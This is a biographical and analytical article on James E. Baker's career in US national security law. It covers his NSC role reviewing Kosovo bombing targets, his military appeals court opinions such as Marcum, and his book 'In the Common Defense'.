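# James E. Baker: his career in national security law and the outlook he brought to Syracuse

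## Baker's posts before Syracuse, and his years as a military appeals judge

James E. Baker is an American lawyer and judge. Since 2018 he has directed the Syracuse University Institute for Security Policy and Law (SPL), a centre that studies national security law and policy, including the law on artificial intelligence (AI) in defence and intelligence. His first publications on AI also date from 2018, late in his career. He had spent most of the previous four decades in government, much of it giving legal advice or judging cases that involved secrecy, speed and violence, and he brought the habits of that work to SPL.

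### Marine, Senate aide, State Department lawyer

A recruiting brochure on the floor of his college post office at Yale led Baker to join the Marine Corps, according to the Federal Bar Association's *Judicial Profile* (2013). He joined the reserve in 1979, served on active duty as an infantry officer from 1982 to 1985, and stayed in the reserve until 2000, according to the curriculum vitae published by Syracuse University College of Law. On active duty he led a rifle platoon and a weapons platoon, was second-in-command of a company, and then aide to the general commanding Camp Lejeune. As a reservist he wrote a revised version of the Marines' field manual on counterinsurgency.

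In *The National Security Process and a Lawyer's Duty*, a talk to senior military lawyers in April 2002, Baker (2002) called this experience "perhaps my most relevant legal training". He explained that infantry officers have to make rapid decisions with incomplete information and then answer for them, and that plenty of very bright lawyers cannot work on that timetable. He also cited endurance, since advice given at midnight has to be as sound as advice given at eight in the morning. His claim is about temperament, and it fits the emergency work he went on to do better than the slower parts of legal practice.

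From 1985 to 1987 Baker worked for Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, handling legislation on defence, intelligence and law enforcement. For a time he was acting chief of staff, in charge of 57 people. According to the Federal Bar Association, Moynihan's service in two Democratic and two Republican administrations appealed to Baker's nonpartisan view of national security. Moynihan urged him to go to law school to prepare for a career in government. Baker graduated from Yale Law School in 1990. While there, he and the international lawyer Michael Reisman wrote *Regulating Covert Action*, a book about operations abroad in which a government hides its role. It was published in 1992.

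By then he was at the State Department, where he was an attorney-adviser from 1990 to 1993. He was one of the staff lawyers in the office of the Legal Adviser, the department's chief lawyer. He advised the bureaus responsible for intelligence, counterterrorism and diplomatic security, and handled extradition requests with countries in the Middle East, Africa and Europe. In a second rotation, he worked on treaties covering air pollution, desertification and shipping.

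He was also the department's liaison to the independent counsel, the special prosecutor who investigated the Iran-Contra affair. In the mid-1980s members of President Reagan's White House staff had helped to sell arms secretly to Iran and had sent some of the proceeds to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, although Congress had cut off military aid to them. Baker recruited and led a team of retired diplomats for the liaison work, and he also dealt with the interagency group that reviewed classified material in the case. The assignment put him close to the record of a secret operation run with little effective legal restraint. A decade later he told the military lawyers that having a legal adviser in the White House would not by itself prevent another Iran-Contra unless the president's national security adviser insisted on hearing the legal advice.

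In 1993 and 1994 he was counsel to two bodies that look at intelligence from outside the agencies, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board and its subcommittee, the Intelligence Oversight Board. Former senior officials and private citizens sat on the advisory board. Baker initiated and drafted a reorganisation of the subcommittee. He also contributed to a report to the president on intelligence during the American intervention in Somalia in 1992 and 1993. After reviewing past decisions in this post, he moved to a job advising on decisions before they were made.

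### The National Security Council, 1994–2000

The National Security Council (NSC) is the White House body through which the president and senior officials decide matters of defence, intelligence and foreign policy. Two committees do much of the preparation. The Principals Committee is made up of cabinet-level officials such as the secretaries of state and defense, and the Deputies Committee of their seconds-in-command. If an ally asked for American troops to guard an airport, for instance, the deputies might work out the options and the objections to each, and the principals would then agree on a recommendation or take their disagreement to the president.

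Baker was the NSC's Deputy Legal Adviser from 1994 to 1997 and its Legal Adviser from 1997 to 2000, and he held both posts as a career civil servant. The Lantern, Ohio State University's student newspaper, reported from a talk he gave there that he had to learn how to present at a principals meeting on his first day.

Baker divided the Legal Adviser's job into three parts. He gave independent advice to the president, the national security adviser and the NSC staff. He acted as the organisation's general counsel, handling personnel questions, document requests and ethics rules on gifts. And he coordinated the lawyers of the other departments, so that a decision reached the president only after the right agencies had reviewed it. The coordination made some of them nervous, because a White House lawyer can become a rival to the departments' own. Baker saw the office as their best chance of influencing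 a presidential decision, since it was the most likely to see every memo and meeting agenda. He also learned to distrust an agency's account of its own powers. He would ask the State Department whether the Defense Department had authority to do something, and vice versa.

Baker used the word "process" to mean who takes part in a decision, in what order, with what information and with what legal review. He thought the process should vary with the case. A clandestine operation against a hidden enemy needs different reviewers and a different timetable from an air campaign against fixed targets. But he thought legal review could always be done within the deadline, if necessary by having the attorney general read the papers beside the president in the Oval Office. He suspected that policymakers' real objection to process was the prospect of disagreement.

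Military operations were part of the job, and in 1999 Baker reviewed bombing targets during NATO's air war over Kosovo. The rules for such reviews come from the law of armed conflict, which governs how force may be used in war. Four principles carry most of the weight:

- **Military objective.** Forces may attack only things that contribute to the enemy's military effort and whose loss would bring a definite military advantage. An ammunition depot qualifies; a school in ordinary use does not.
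- **Necessity.** They may use only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires. A unit that needs to silence one gun has no licence to burn the farms around it.
- **Discrimination.** They must direct attacks at military targets and tell these apart from civilians. Shelling a whole town because enemy soldiers are somewhere in it breaks this rule.
- **Proportionality.** Even a lawful target is off limits if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, as it would be if destroying a single parked army truck meant bringing down a crowded apartment block.

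Some of the officials Baker advised regarded international law as "soft" and domestic criminal law as "hard". He pointed out that the law of armed conflict was both international law and domestic criminal law, because a federal statute criminalizes specified war crimes committed by or against Americans. He taught policymakers its principles before the Kosovo campaign began because he thought they should not first hear about proportionality on a conference call at three in the morning.

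### The Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces

President Clinton nominated Baker to the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces in 2000. Roll Call's *Law in the Real World* (2007) reports that at his investiture Janet Reno, Clinton's attorney general, recalled him coming into her office "in his measured way", carrying a locked bag. He sat for fifteen years, serving as chief judge from 2011 to 2015, and has been a senior judge of the court since. In 2023 he also became a part-time judge of the Data Protection Review Court, which reviews complaints about American interception of communications.

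The court is the highest in the military justice system, and its judges are civilians. A service member accused of a crime is tried by court-martial. A senior commander convenes it, brings the charges and chooses the members, who do roughly what a jury does. Appeals go first to a court of military judges within the service concerned and then, on questions of law, to Baker's court, whose five judges serve fifteen-year terms. The Supreme Court can review its decisions. Congress set up the system in 1950, after about 1.7 million courts-martial during the Second World War had left many veterans with a low opinion of military justice. In *The Importance of Building Fires*, a retrospective on his time as a judge, Baker (2014) particularly emphasized civilian control. He thought the principle was "lost, or perhaps merely diluted" when Congress voted in 2013 to let retired officers join the court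 after a seven-year wait.

The court hears only criminal cases. It must review death sentences and hear appeals by the government. Other convicted service members have to petition for review, and in Baker's time they could do so only if their sentence included at least a year's confinement or a punitive discharge. The court took a case if two of its five judges voted to hear it. According to the Federal Bar Association, Baker considered deciding which petitions to grant as important as writing opinions, because no other civilian court would ever look at most petitioners' cases. By his estimate, well over half of the cases he saw involved sexual assault, and child pornography was the other large group. A judge on this court therefore spends much more time on searches, confessions and rules of evidence than on the conduct of war. Baker wrote almost 300 opinions, or about twenty a year.

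The court's docket shrank during Baker's tenure. Petitions fell from about 2,000 in 2000 to about 1,000 in 2013, and the number of cases heard in a term ranged from 76 in 2005–2006 down to 33 in 2011–2012. Fidell (2023), in *The Case for Termination of the United States Court of Appeals*, proposed closing the court and giving its work to the civilian federal appeals court in Washington. He cited the "plummeting caseload" and the steady convergence of military and civilian law. Hargis (2024), in *A Bridge Too Far*, replied that closing the court would harm national security and make both systems less efficient. Baker's retrospective could support either side. He wrote that the judges' expertise comes from repetition, and he worried that counsel and trial judges with fewer cases to try would make more mistakes.

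A state chief justice had told Baker that learning to be a judge would take three years. Baker doubted it, because he had come from places where a newcomer who did not know the work in three days was gone. Then his first opinion took him "forever". He got unstuck by writing it as he had written at the NSC, as a memorandum to the president that set out the question and the options for resolving it. The fires of the title refer to a winter exercise at Quantico, where a major found Baker and his fellow lieutenants freezing and ordered them to build a fire. Baker took from this a lesson about perspective that applied to both judging and life.

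Another theme of the same article is that judges need someone to judge them. Baker regretted not drawing up a report card for himself at the outset, and thought he might have asked his law clerks to fill it in after they left. His best criticism came from David Baldus, a law professor at Iowa who questioned him each spring about the past year's opinions. Baker sometimes hid under his desk to avoid the questioning. He also criticized the arrangements for military trial judges, who had no fixed term and competed for promotion as officers. In 2015 he published a lecture, *What Process is Due*, on the role of judging in national security.

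#### *United States v. Marcum* (2004)

Baker's best-known opinion concerns how far a new constitutional right applies in the armed forces. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a Texas law against same-sex sodomy, holding that the Constitution protects adults' liberty in their private, consensual sexual lives. Military law had its own ban, Article 125, which covered all sodomy, consensual or not.

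Eric Marcum was an Air Force technical sergeant in Nebraska who trained and supervised Persian-speaking intelligence analysts. Junior airmen often slept at his home off base after parties. One of them, a subordinate, testified that he woke on the couch to find Marcum performing oral sex on him. Marcum testified that whatever happened was mutual. On that charge, the court-martial acquitted him of forcible sodomy but convicted him of non-forcible sodomy. It also convicted him of several other offences. The Supreme Court decided *Lawrence* while his appeal was pending.

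Both sides in *United States v. Marcum* (2004) wanted a broad ruling. Marcum argued that Article 125 was void on its face, or at least as applied to him, and the American Civil Liberties Union and others supported him, noting that the ban reached even married couples in their own homes. The government answered that *Lawrence* was about civilians, and that Congress had found in 1993 that homosexual conduct endangered morale and discipline. Baker, writing for himself and three colleagues, gave neither side its rule. Constitutional rights apply to service members unless the text or scope of the right plainly excludes them, he held, and Congress had acted ten years before *Lawrence* changed the law. But he also declined to strike down the whole article, warning against "sweeping constitutional pronouncements" that might miss the nuance of military life. A court should instead take each conviction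 on its facts and ask three questions:

1. Was the conduct of a kind that falls within the liberty *Lawrence* protects, meaning private, consensual activity between adults?
2. Did it involve anything the Supreme Court had set aside in *Lawrence*, such as minors, public conduct, prostitution, or a relationship in which a person might not easily refuse?
3. Are there further factors, relevant only in the military, that change the nature or reach of the right?

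Baker assumed without deciding that Marcum passed the first test, but found that he failed the second. Marcum supervised and rated the airman, Air Force rules prohibited such relationships, and he admitted knowing that he should not have one. Because the airman might have found it hard to refuse, the conduct fell outside the protected liberty, and the court never reached the third question. The court upheld the convictions but threw out the sentence because Marcum's lawyer had given the court-martial a graphic twenty-page statement that Marcum had written only for his lawyers. Chief Judge Susan Crawford wrote separately, agreeing with the result only in part.

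Rank decided the case. The same private act between two airmen of equal grade in different units would have passed the second test, and the outcome would have depended on a third question that nobody had yet answered. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy immediately described the decision as one about hierarchy that left open whether *Lawrence* protects service members in general. Baker's method spares a court from ruling on situations it has not seen, but service members and trial judges have to guess at the rule until a later case settles it. In *United States v. Rocha* (2026), the same court upheld the reversal of an airman's conviction for indecent conduct alone in his barracks room. The lower court had applied the *Marcum* factors and found the conduct constitutionally protected. The higher court upheld the result on another ground and left the constitutional question undecided, almost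 22 years after Baker's opinion.

#### *Center for Constitutional Rights v. United States* (2013)

Nine years later Baker was in the minority in a case about secrecy. The Army was preparing to try Chelsea Manning, then known as Bradley, an intelligence analyst accused of leaking classified records that WikiLeaks published. A legal advocacy group, several journalists and WikiLeaks asked for access to the filings, court orders and transcripts.

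The majority in *Center for Constitutional Rights v. United States* (2013) dismissed the request for lack of jurisdiction, without reaching its merits. Judge Scott Stucky, writing for three of the five judges, reasoned that Congress had allowed the court to act "only with respect to the findings and sentence" of a court-martial. The people making the request were not parties to the trial, and the documents they wanted would affect neither. An earlier case had been decided differently, but the accused in that case had joined the press in asking for an open hearing, while Manning had declined to take part. Stucky also relied on a 1999 Supreme Court decision that the military appeals court did not oversee everything connected with military justice.

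Baker dissented, joined by Senior Judge Walter Cox. He wrote that the rules for courts-martial require open trials and that reviewing how a military judge applies those rules is the core of the court's work: "That is what we do." He thought the majority had read one provision without considering the rest of the system. Disputes over public access always come up before there is a verdict, he argued, so a court that can act only on verdicts can never settle them in time. Civilian federal courts would have to step in, but they would reach different results in different places, and it was unclear which of them could hear disputes from trials held overseas. More probably, they would stay out of a trial in progress, leaving nobody to review the judge's ruling until it was too late to matter.

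The wording of the statute and the Supreme Court's warning both favour Stucky. Baker has the stronger argument on consequences, though a judge who uses consequences to justify wider jurisdiction for his own court invites some suspicion. He did not say that the public should see the Manning papers. Cox, in a second dissent that Baker joined, would have sent the matter back to the trial judge to decide, and called it a case "about process". In his opinions in this case and in *Marcum*, Baker avoided a general rule about the right itself and concentrated on who should decide, and on what facts.

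### From the bench to AI, 2015–2018

Baker's term ended in 2015, and for the next two years he taught at Georgetown's law school, partly through tabletop exercises in which students act out a national security crisis. From 2015 to 2018 he also chaired the American Bar Association's Standing Committee on Law and National Security, which runs conferences and publications for lawyers in the field. He increased the committee's law school and university sponsors from three to eight and started a podcast, *National Security Law Today*, which has since passed 200 episodes.

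Baker's recorded work on AI begins in 2017, when he took up a fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) intended to bring former senior officials together with scholars. There he did research that became his 2021 book on AI and national security law, *The Centaur's Dilemma*, and ran an informal seminar for military officers. In March 2018 he lectured at MIT on the same subject under the title "A Dangerous Nonchalance".

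Over the same months he was a consultant to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the agency that funds high-risk research for the American intelligence services. According to Syracuse University College of Law, he advised IARPA's director on the domestic and international law, norms and codes of conduct that bear on emerging technologies, with a focus on AI. The assignment ended in a 250-page report. The work resembled what he had done at the NSC, because he was explaining the law to the head of an agency while the agency's choices were still open.

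## Reviewing bombing targets in the Kosovo air war, 1999

From 24 March to 9 June 1999, NATO aircraft bombed Serbia and Kosovo, then both parts of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, to make President Slobodan Milošević stop driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo. Fourteen of NATO's nineteen member states had forces in the operation, and the alliance decided by consensus, so any member government could hold up a decision. The allies acted without authorization from the UN Security Council, and lawyers disagreed sharply about whether the war was legal. Baker's target reviews dealt with the narrower question of how the United States used force once it was fighting.

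Baker described this work at a Naval War College conference in August 2001. *Legal and Ethical Lessons of NATO's Kosovo Campaign* (Wall, 2002) includes his talk alongside one by Lieutenant General Michael Short, who had commanded the air campaign and was much more critical of it. Baker also adapted his talk into an article, *When Lawyers Advise Presidents in Wartime* (2002). He was assessing a process he had helped design, and he named no individual targets because he felt bound to protect confidential deliberations.

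### Teaching, categories and single targets

Before the bombing, Baker briefed the president, the attorney general and the NSC's senior committees. These briefings saved time later and helped secure the lawyer's place in discussions of targets. He expected officials who had heard a good briefing to want a lawyer there, and not to dismiss the advice as "kibitzing on operational matters". He had noticed that writers on Kosovo nearly always treated limits on civilian casualties as a political constraint and rarely as a legal one.

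During the campaign Baker reviewed categories of targets, such as air defences or lines of communication. Commanders in Europe almost always chose the individual targets within a category. Baker checked that the category was consistent with the president's constitutional authority and earlier orders. He told the military lawyers in 2002 that he did much of this at meetings of the Principals and Deputies Committees, often one or two a day. Afterwards he sent the national security adviser, Samuel Berger, a fuller analysis of the legal problems ahead.

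Baker thought cabinet officials had good reason to discuss targets. A secretary of state who had to answer a worried foreign minister needed to understand the campaign. Some officials also knew more than a military staff officer would about where the Serbian leadership was vulnerable.

His third role was to review individual targets. NATO flew about 10,000 strike sorties against some 2,000 targets. Baker and Berger reviewed two or three hundred of the targets, or 10 to 15 per cent, and President Clinton reviewed a smaller number that Baker did not specify. Most of the targets that went to the president carried a higher risk of civilian deaths, American losses or trouble with an ally, and they tended to raise the harder legal questions.

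Baker reviewed these targets at the White House after military lawyers had already examined them, and he called himself a "fail-safe". An official with the power to approve a target could also change it, and Baker wanted a lawyer to see any late change before the strike. He also worried that an ally's legal objection would prevail by default if no lawyer was there to answer it.

### How a target reached the president

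Suppose military planners proposed bombing a radio relay tower that both the army and a television channel used, on the edge of a Serbian town. Lawyers at European Command, the American headquarters for the region, would review the proposal first. According to Dunlap's *Law and Military Interventions* (2001), Air Force lawyers reviewing a target study a folder of images and intelligence on its military purpose. Analysts project casualties by combining population data with estimates of the blast and fragments from a particular weapon.

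If the tower was sensitive enough to go to the president, its file went to the White House from the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. Baker followed it through the chairman's lawyer, Admiral Mike Lohr, who worked with the Defense Department's general counsel. Baker had persuaded Berger and the chairman to accept this single channel, so it had the backing of the chain of command. The channel also let him start work before the file arrived. He and Lohr handled hundreds of targets together and came to know each other's vocabulary and tone.

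Baker put the same legal questions to each target:

1. What is the military objective?
2. What harm might the strike do to civilians and their property?
3. Have the planners taken all appropriate measures to reduce that harm and to separate military from civilian objects?
4. Does the briefing paper set out the issues quickly and clearly for the president and the principals?

For the tower, he would have needed to know what the army sent through it and who worked there at night.

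Baker had a second checklist for the process. He checked whether the president and his advisers had all the relevant facts, whether anyone had identified the strike's longer-term effects, whether the file had been through the right steps, and whether anyone who ought to see it had been left out. His usual example of such a person was the attorney general, since Congress or the press might later ask for her view of the president's authority. He admitted that these questions were not inherently legal, but he thought a lawyer was often the best person to ask them because the lawyer had less of a stake in the policy.

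He gave his advice in writing where he could, because he felt he should be as accountable for his legal agreement as the president was for the decision. Written advice was also more likely than a spoken remark to reach busy officials, and he found that they applied what they had read when they attended meetings without him.

In the Oval Office, the president listened to a description of each target, looked through the briefing materials and sometimes asked a question. Baker missed only one deadline for his legal review during the campaign. The target was already on the president's list, and when the briefing reached it, Baker asked him to set it aside until the review was complete. Baker did not say what the target was or what happened to it. This episode is the clearest evidence that the legal review could stop a strike, at least temporarily.

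Baker identified informal lobbying as the weak point in the process. He sometimes heard that a senior person was pushing to include a target in the next presidential briefing, and he sent such suggestions back through the normal review. He said that if he were to strengthen the process, he would allow no shortcuts based on rank.

### Dual-use targets

The hardest legal problem was deciding what counted as a military objective. Under the usual test, a target must contribute to military action, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage. This test comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States had not ratified the protocol, but lawyers generally accept the test as customary law.

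Short gave the example of a factory that made cars from midnight to noon and tank turrets the rest of the day. It qualified as a target because of the turrets. He knew that bombing it might put two thousand people out of work and send them to protest outside Milošević's palace, but he insisted that this could not be the reason for the strike.

Now suppose the factory made only cars, but its profits funded the regime and therefore its army. In what the military calls effects-based targeting, planners decide what result they want, such as Milošević giving in, and look for objects whose loss would bring it about. They might well choose the car factory, but it probably doesn't meet the legal definition, because it supplies money and nothing that soldiers use. Baker thought the two approaches might be "on a collision course". The legal limit frustrated officials because bombing such a place might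 shorten the war and so spare more civilians.

Milošević's dictatorship made targets even harder to classify because it could switch a factory or media relay tower between civilian and military use, and no domestic court would stop it. In the US, by contrast, the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952. Baker found that these dual-use targets fell along a continuum, but the law required classifying each one as either military or civilian.

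He said he was not arguing for a change in the law. He warned that a looser definition would start a slide towards "collateral calamity", and he maintained that the United States had applied the strict test throughout. Once revenue counts as a military contribution, most of a country's export industry becomes a target. Yet a few minutes later he wondered whether the definition "deserves another look". He asked whether it pushed armies towards longer wars and ground combat, and whether it protected commanders from prosecution when they had judged in good faith. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Perhaps he wanted scholars to reopen the question while government lawyers kept to the rule. He added that he and his colleagues had never squarely faced a target that would end the war with little harm to civilians but failed the test.

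Others were less cautious. The law professor Ruth Wedgwood argued in *Propositions on the Law of War after the Kosovo Campaign* (2002) that a war to prevent ethnic expulsions had to end quickly, and that lawyers could take this into account, "albeit awkwardly", when they measured military advantage. After the 1991 Gulf War, the British scholar Françoise Hampson had suggested a change in the other direction, which would require planners to consider the cumulative effect on civilians of attacks on infrastructure.

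The legality of a strike can depend on the reason for it, as with NATO's bombing of the Serbian state television studios in Belgrade on 23 April 1999, which killed between 10 and 17 people. NATO said that the building was part of a network that carried military communications and part of Milošević's propaganda machinery. A committee set up by the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) found the attack legally acceptable insofar as it was aimed at communications. Propaganda alone would have been a doubtful ground, because lowering public morale was unlikely to bring a concrete military advantage. Broadcasting reportedly resumed within hours. The committee recommended no investigation, but Amnesty International was still calling for one ten years later, according to AFP's *Amnesty urges NATO to probe deadly Serb TV bombing* (2009).

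### The charge of micromanagement

Thoughtful officers kept asking Baker why the president had insisted on approving every air target. They were thinking of President Lyndon Johnson choosing bombing targets from maps of Vietnam. Baker replied that Clinton had seen only a fraction of the targets. He also defended the reviews Clinton did conduct. A single strike could bring down an allied government, close a runway NATO needed or break NATO's consensus, and allies with concerns telephoned the president. Some targets went beyond what Clinton had already authorized. The public would also hold him responsible for the results, whoever had picked the target.

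Short, who had flown in the Vietnam era, himself made the comparison with Johnson. He said political leaders in Washington, London, Paris, Rome and Berlin had approved individual fixed targets, leaving him free to choose only mobile ones such as tanks. After a daylight attack on a bridge near Niš while about twenty civilians were on or near it, his superiors allowed him to bomb bridges only between ten at night and three in the morning. He complained that this made his crews predictable. More than once, London rejected a target when dozens of aircraft were within ten minutes of entering Serbian airspace. Short called the result "victory by happenstance more than victory by design".

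Much of Short's complaint concerns the allies, and Baker partly agreed. He told the military lawyers that consensus among nineteen democracies had made the process complicated and "sometimes dysfunctional", but that the American chain of command had not. Short also accepted a good deal of political control. He would have shown the leaders whole categories of targets and let them put particular ones on a no-strike list. A strike would then go ahead unless a leader objected, whereas under Baker's scheme the sensitive targets waited for approval. Short's scheme is faster, but it depends on leaders noticing any dangerous target on a long list.

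Baker's appeal to success is the weakest part of his defence. He considered it "highly relevant" that the alliance had held together and achieved its aims. Short agreed that Milošević had accepted all of NATO's terms but thought he would have done so sooner if the campaign had been better run, so the outcome doesn't show which of them was right about the reviews.

Baker returned to the subject after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *LBJ's Ghost* (Baker 2003), he took his view that process should vary with the case and applied it to the president's part in targeting. He called for a process that was both militarily effective and legally sound.

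### The charge of "hyperlegalism"

The political scientist Richard Betts blamed the lawyers more directly. In *Compromised Command* (2001), a review of the memoir by NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, he complained of "hyperlegalism". In a passage that Dunlap quotes, he wrote that NATO's lawyers had become "in effect, its tactical commanders" and had constrained even the preparations for decisive combat.

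In his talk, Baker addressed the complaint that NATO should have hit Belgrade hard at the start, though he did not mention Betts. He said the allies had agreed on a phased campaign, and that this political limit took effect well before any legal one. He conceded that the law could matter in another war, because a lawyer would find it difficult to approve bombing major military targets in a capital if officials believed a symbolic show of force would be enough.

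This answers the charge about the pace of the campaign better than the charge about individual targets. Baker said that an ally's objection could mix policy with law. Short said that some governments refused targets because their lawyers did not consider them valid military objectives. Law therefore shaped what NATO bombed, though much of that influence came from outside Washington.

Dunlap, an Air Force colonel and lawyer, thought commanders wanted lawyers for practical reasons. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American strike on a Baghdad bunker killed families sheltering inside. Dunlap considered the strike lawful, but the pictures alarmed coalition leaders, who then put the city virtually off limits. A lawyer who helps avoid such an incident may leave a commander with more freedom. Dunlap also guessed that the influence of international law on American operations had peaked with Kosovo.

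### The tribunal's findings

The ICTY committee estimated that the bombing killed about 500 civilians and saw no sign that the campaign aimed to cause substantial civilian casualties. It recommended against investigating any incident. ICTY's *Prosecutor's Report on the Nato Bombing Campaign* (2000) announced that the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, agreed. Baker overstated this outcome when he told the conference that the tribunal had found "our actions were indeed lawful". The committee had decided only that the evidence did not justify a criminal investigation. It worked entirely from documents and, as CBS News reported, did not interview the people who had directed or flown the campaign.

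A White House review also could not have prevented some of the worst incidents. Near Djakovica, pilots who were picking out targets from the air mistook refugees for a military convoy and killed 70 to 75 people.

In another case, high-level approval of a target may have affected a pilot's decision. On 12 April an aircraft bombed a railway bridge at Grdelica just as a passenger train reached it, then returned and bombed the bridge again, hitting the train both times. At least ten people died. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski told the Naval War College conference that the highest American authorities had approved the bridge as a target. He defended the second bomb partly by arguing that the pilot could assume the approval process had already taken civilian casualties into account. But nobody in Washington had known that a train would be there. The committee disagreed over whether the crew had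 been reckless in dropping the second bomb, though all its members opposed an investigation.

The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May killed three people. Baker's process checklist was meant to catch this kind of failure. An intelligence officer had used an unsuitable map technique to locate a Yugoslav military procurement office and marked the embassy instead. None of the reviewers noticed. Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering later explained that they had not consulted anyone who might have recognized the building. Late in the process, another intelligence officer began to suspect a mistake, but the warning never reached the senior managers who might have stopped the strike.

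## "In the Common Defense" (2007): law as part of security

In the summer of 2007, while still on the military appeals court, Baker published *In the Common Defense*, a general account of the field he had practised at the White House. The book covers the Constitution, wiretapping, the NSC, intelligence, military force and homeland security, and ends with a chapter on the national security lawyer. In his talks he had used Kosovo to illustrate how presidents make decisions, but the book addresses the wider question of what law contributes to a country's safety.

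### The four threats

In the *Introduction*, Baker listed four threats that he considered immediate and potentially catastrophic:

1. Terrorists may attack the United States with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. The government's defences against such an attack may damage American democracy, and do so permanently, because the danger has no foreseeable end.
3. Americans may disagree about the threat and settle on a compromise that protects neither their safety nor their values.
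4. The effort, together with the war in Iraq, may leave the country too distracted, divided or exhausted to deal with nuclear proliferation, pandemics, environmental damage and other dangers.

Only the first of these comes from an enemy. Americans would do the other three to themselves.

The third is the least obvious, because compromise is usually considered a virtue in a democracy. Suppose one party wants the police to search every bag on the subway, the other wants no searches without suspicion, and they agree on one bag in ten. Passengers lose some privacy, and a bomber still has a nine-in-ten chance of getting through. Roll Call reported that Baker worried about leaders who saw security and liberty as a zero-sum choice, and wanted them to look for policies that served both. He knew such policies might be hard to find. In his 2002 talk to military lawyers, he quoted Alexander Hamilton's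 warning that people in continual danger eventually accept "the risk of being less free", and told the lawyers to alert policymakers to that tension.

### Why law counts as a security tool

Baker defined national security law as "the substance, process, and practice of law". For a wiretap, the substance is the legal standard the government has to meet, and the process is the route an application takes through the Justice Department to a judge. The practice is what people actually do, such as whether anyone tells the lawyer about the plan while there is still time to change it.

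In the chapter *National Security Law*, Baker gave three reasons why security depends on law: it enables the government to act, protects liberty, and provides a framework for judging whether the government's efforts are legal and effective. Intelligence, the military, law enforcement and diplomacy all get their powers from law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for example, lets the president freeze foreign assets in response to a threat. Statutes also limit those powers, as the National Security Act does when it bars the Central Intelligence Agency from internal security work.

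It is hard to dispute that a government that acts through statutes needs them to act. Baker made a bolder claim in the book, quoted by Roll Call, that "good faith application of law results in better security". He had made the same claim about process in 2002, explaining that a sound process could help by bringing the right people together with the best information available, catching oversights and making somebody accountable. His evidence was his own experience. The claim is plausible for decisions that go wrong because somebody missed a fact, but weaker where everyone knows the facts and the law still forbids something useful. Baker had faced that problem over Kosovo, where he conceded that the strict definition of a military target might prolong a war.

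### A strong president, subject to appraisal

In *Constitutional Framework*, Baker identified three structural limits on the president's security powers. First, the president shares those powers with Congress, and each also has powers of its own. Second, the federal government has only the powers the Constitution lists, while the states keep the rest, including ordinary policing. Third, the Bill of Rights protects individual liberty by restricting the government's authority. The second limit became more important after 2001, because a governor, a city fire chief or a hospital technician might be the first to deal with an attack. In his talk, Baker had said this required "vertical" process in addition to the usual coordination among federal agencies.

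These limits leave much open. Baker acknowledged that settled rules are "elusive" when the Constitution touches on national security, and that theory often takes their place. Courts seldom settle these questions, partly because the law restricts which disputes they can hear. Baker thought his new contribution, if he had made one, was recognizing how much informal practice shapes constitutional law. For instance, a president's lawyer and a department's lawyer might agree by telephone on how much to tell Congress about an operation. No court will review their decision, but the next lawyer with the same problem may follow it. Baker concluded that national security lawyers must take part in informal practice as fully as in formal practice.

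The executive branch acts more often than Congress or the courts, and much of what it does is secret, so if practice makes law, the executive makes most of it. This problem affects the whole book, and Baker saw part of it. In *National Security Process*, he warned that procedures improvised in an emergency may become normal when the emergency never ends. But he did not want a weaker president. He thought the Constitution, the statutes and the executive's practical advantages all put the president at the centre, and that a perpetual terrorist threat would keep him there. The open question was whether the president would use an effective process "subject to meaningful policy and legal appraisal".

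Baker used "appraisal" to mean review of a decision and its results, from inside and outside the executive branch. He treated Congress, the media and non-governmental organizations as parts of the national security process, and he returned to appraisal in passages on the NSC, the war power, military command and homeland security. In *Intelligence*, he called the presidency the engine of counterterrorism and lawyers its navigators, who should help to review an activity before, during and after it. One of his worked examples was rendition, the transfer of a suspect to another country. A lawyer might ask before a transfer whether the receiving country tortures prisoners, and somebody would have to find out afterwards whether that country had kept its promises.

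### The example of warrantless surveillance

In *Electronic Surveillance*, Baker applied the constitutional framework to a dispute that was still going on when the book appeared. He first recounted how Americans tapped telegraph lines in the Civil War and how presidents in the landline era routinely authorized wiretaps to collect foreign intelligence. In the 1970s a Senate investigation, the Church Committee, found that intelligence agencies had also wiretapped without warrants a congressman, congressional staff, journalists and an antiwar group.

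Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). To wiretap a suspected foreign agent in the United States, the government must normally get the attorney general's approval and apply to a special court. A judge then decides, without hearing from the target, whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without going to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The programme became public in December 2005. In a typical case, the NSA might use a cable on American soil to intercept a call from a suspected al-Qaeda member in Pakistan to a number in Ohio.

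Within weeks, the Congressional Research Service examined the two main defences of the programme in *Presidential Authority to Conduct Warrantless Electronic Surveillance to Gather Foreign Intelligence Information* (2006). One defence, based on the Constitution, was that the president is commander in chief, that intercepting enemy messages is a normal part of war, and that earlier presidents had done it without asking a judge. A later law review article, *FISA Section 702*, takes this reasoning furthest, arguing that Congress cannot add to the Constitution's limits on the president's power to collect intelligence on foreigners abroad. That argument would cover the man in Pakistan, but it is harder to apply to the person in Ohio.

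The administration also argued in its defence that Congress had already given permission. Days after the attacks, Congress had authorized the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible, and the administration said such force included intercepting the enemy's communications.

The case against the programme starts with FISA's text, in which Congress made the statutory procedures the exclusive means of conducting this kind of surveillance. Congress also provided for wartime by letting the president act without court orders for fifteen days after a declaration of war. A general resolution on force that never mentions wiretaps is a poor basis for overriding these provisions. Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the 1952 steel seizure case, in which he wrote that presidential power is at its lowest when the president defies the expressed will of Congress, weakens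 the constitutional defence. The long history of presidential wiretapping doesn't help much either, because most of it came before Congress had legislated.

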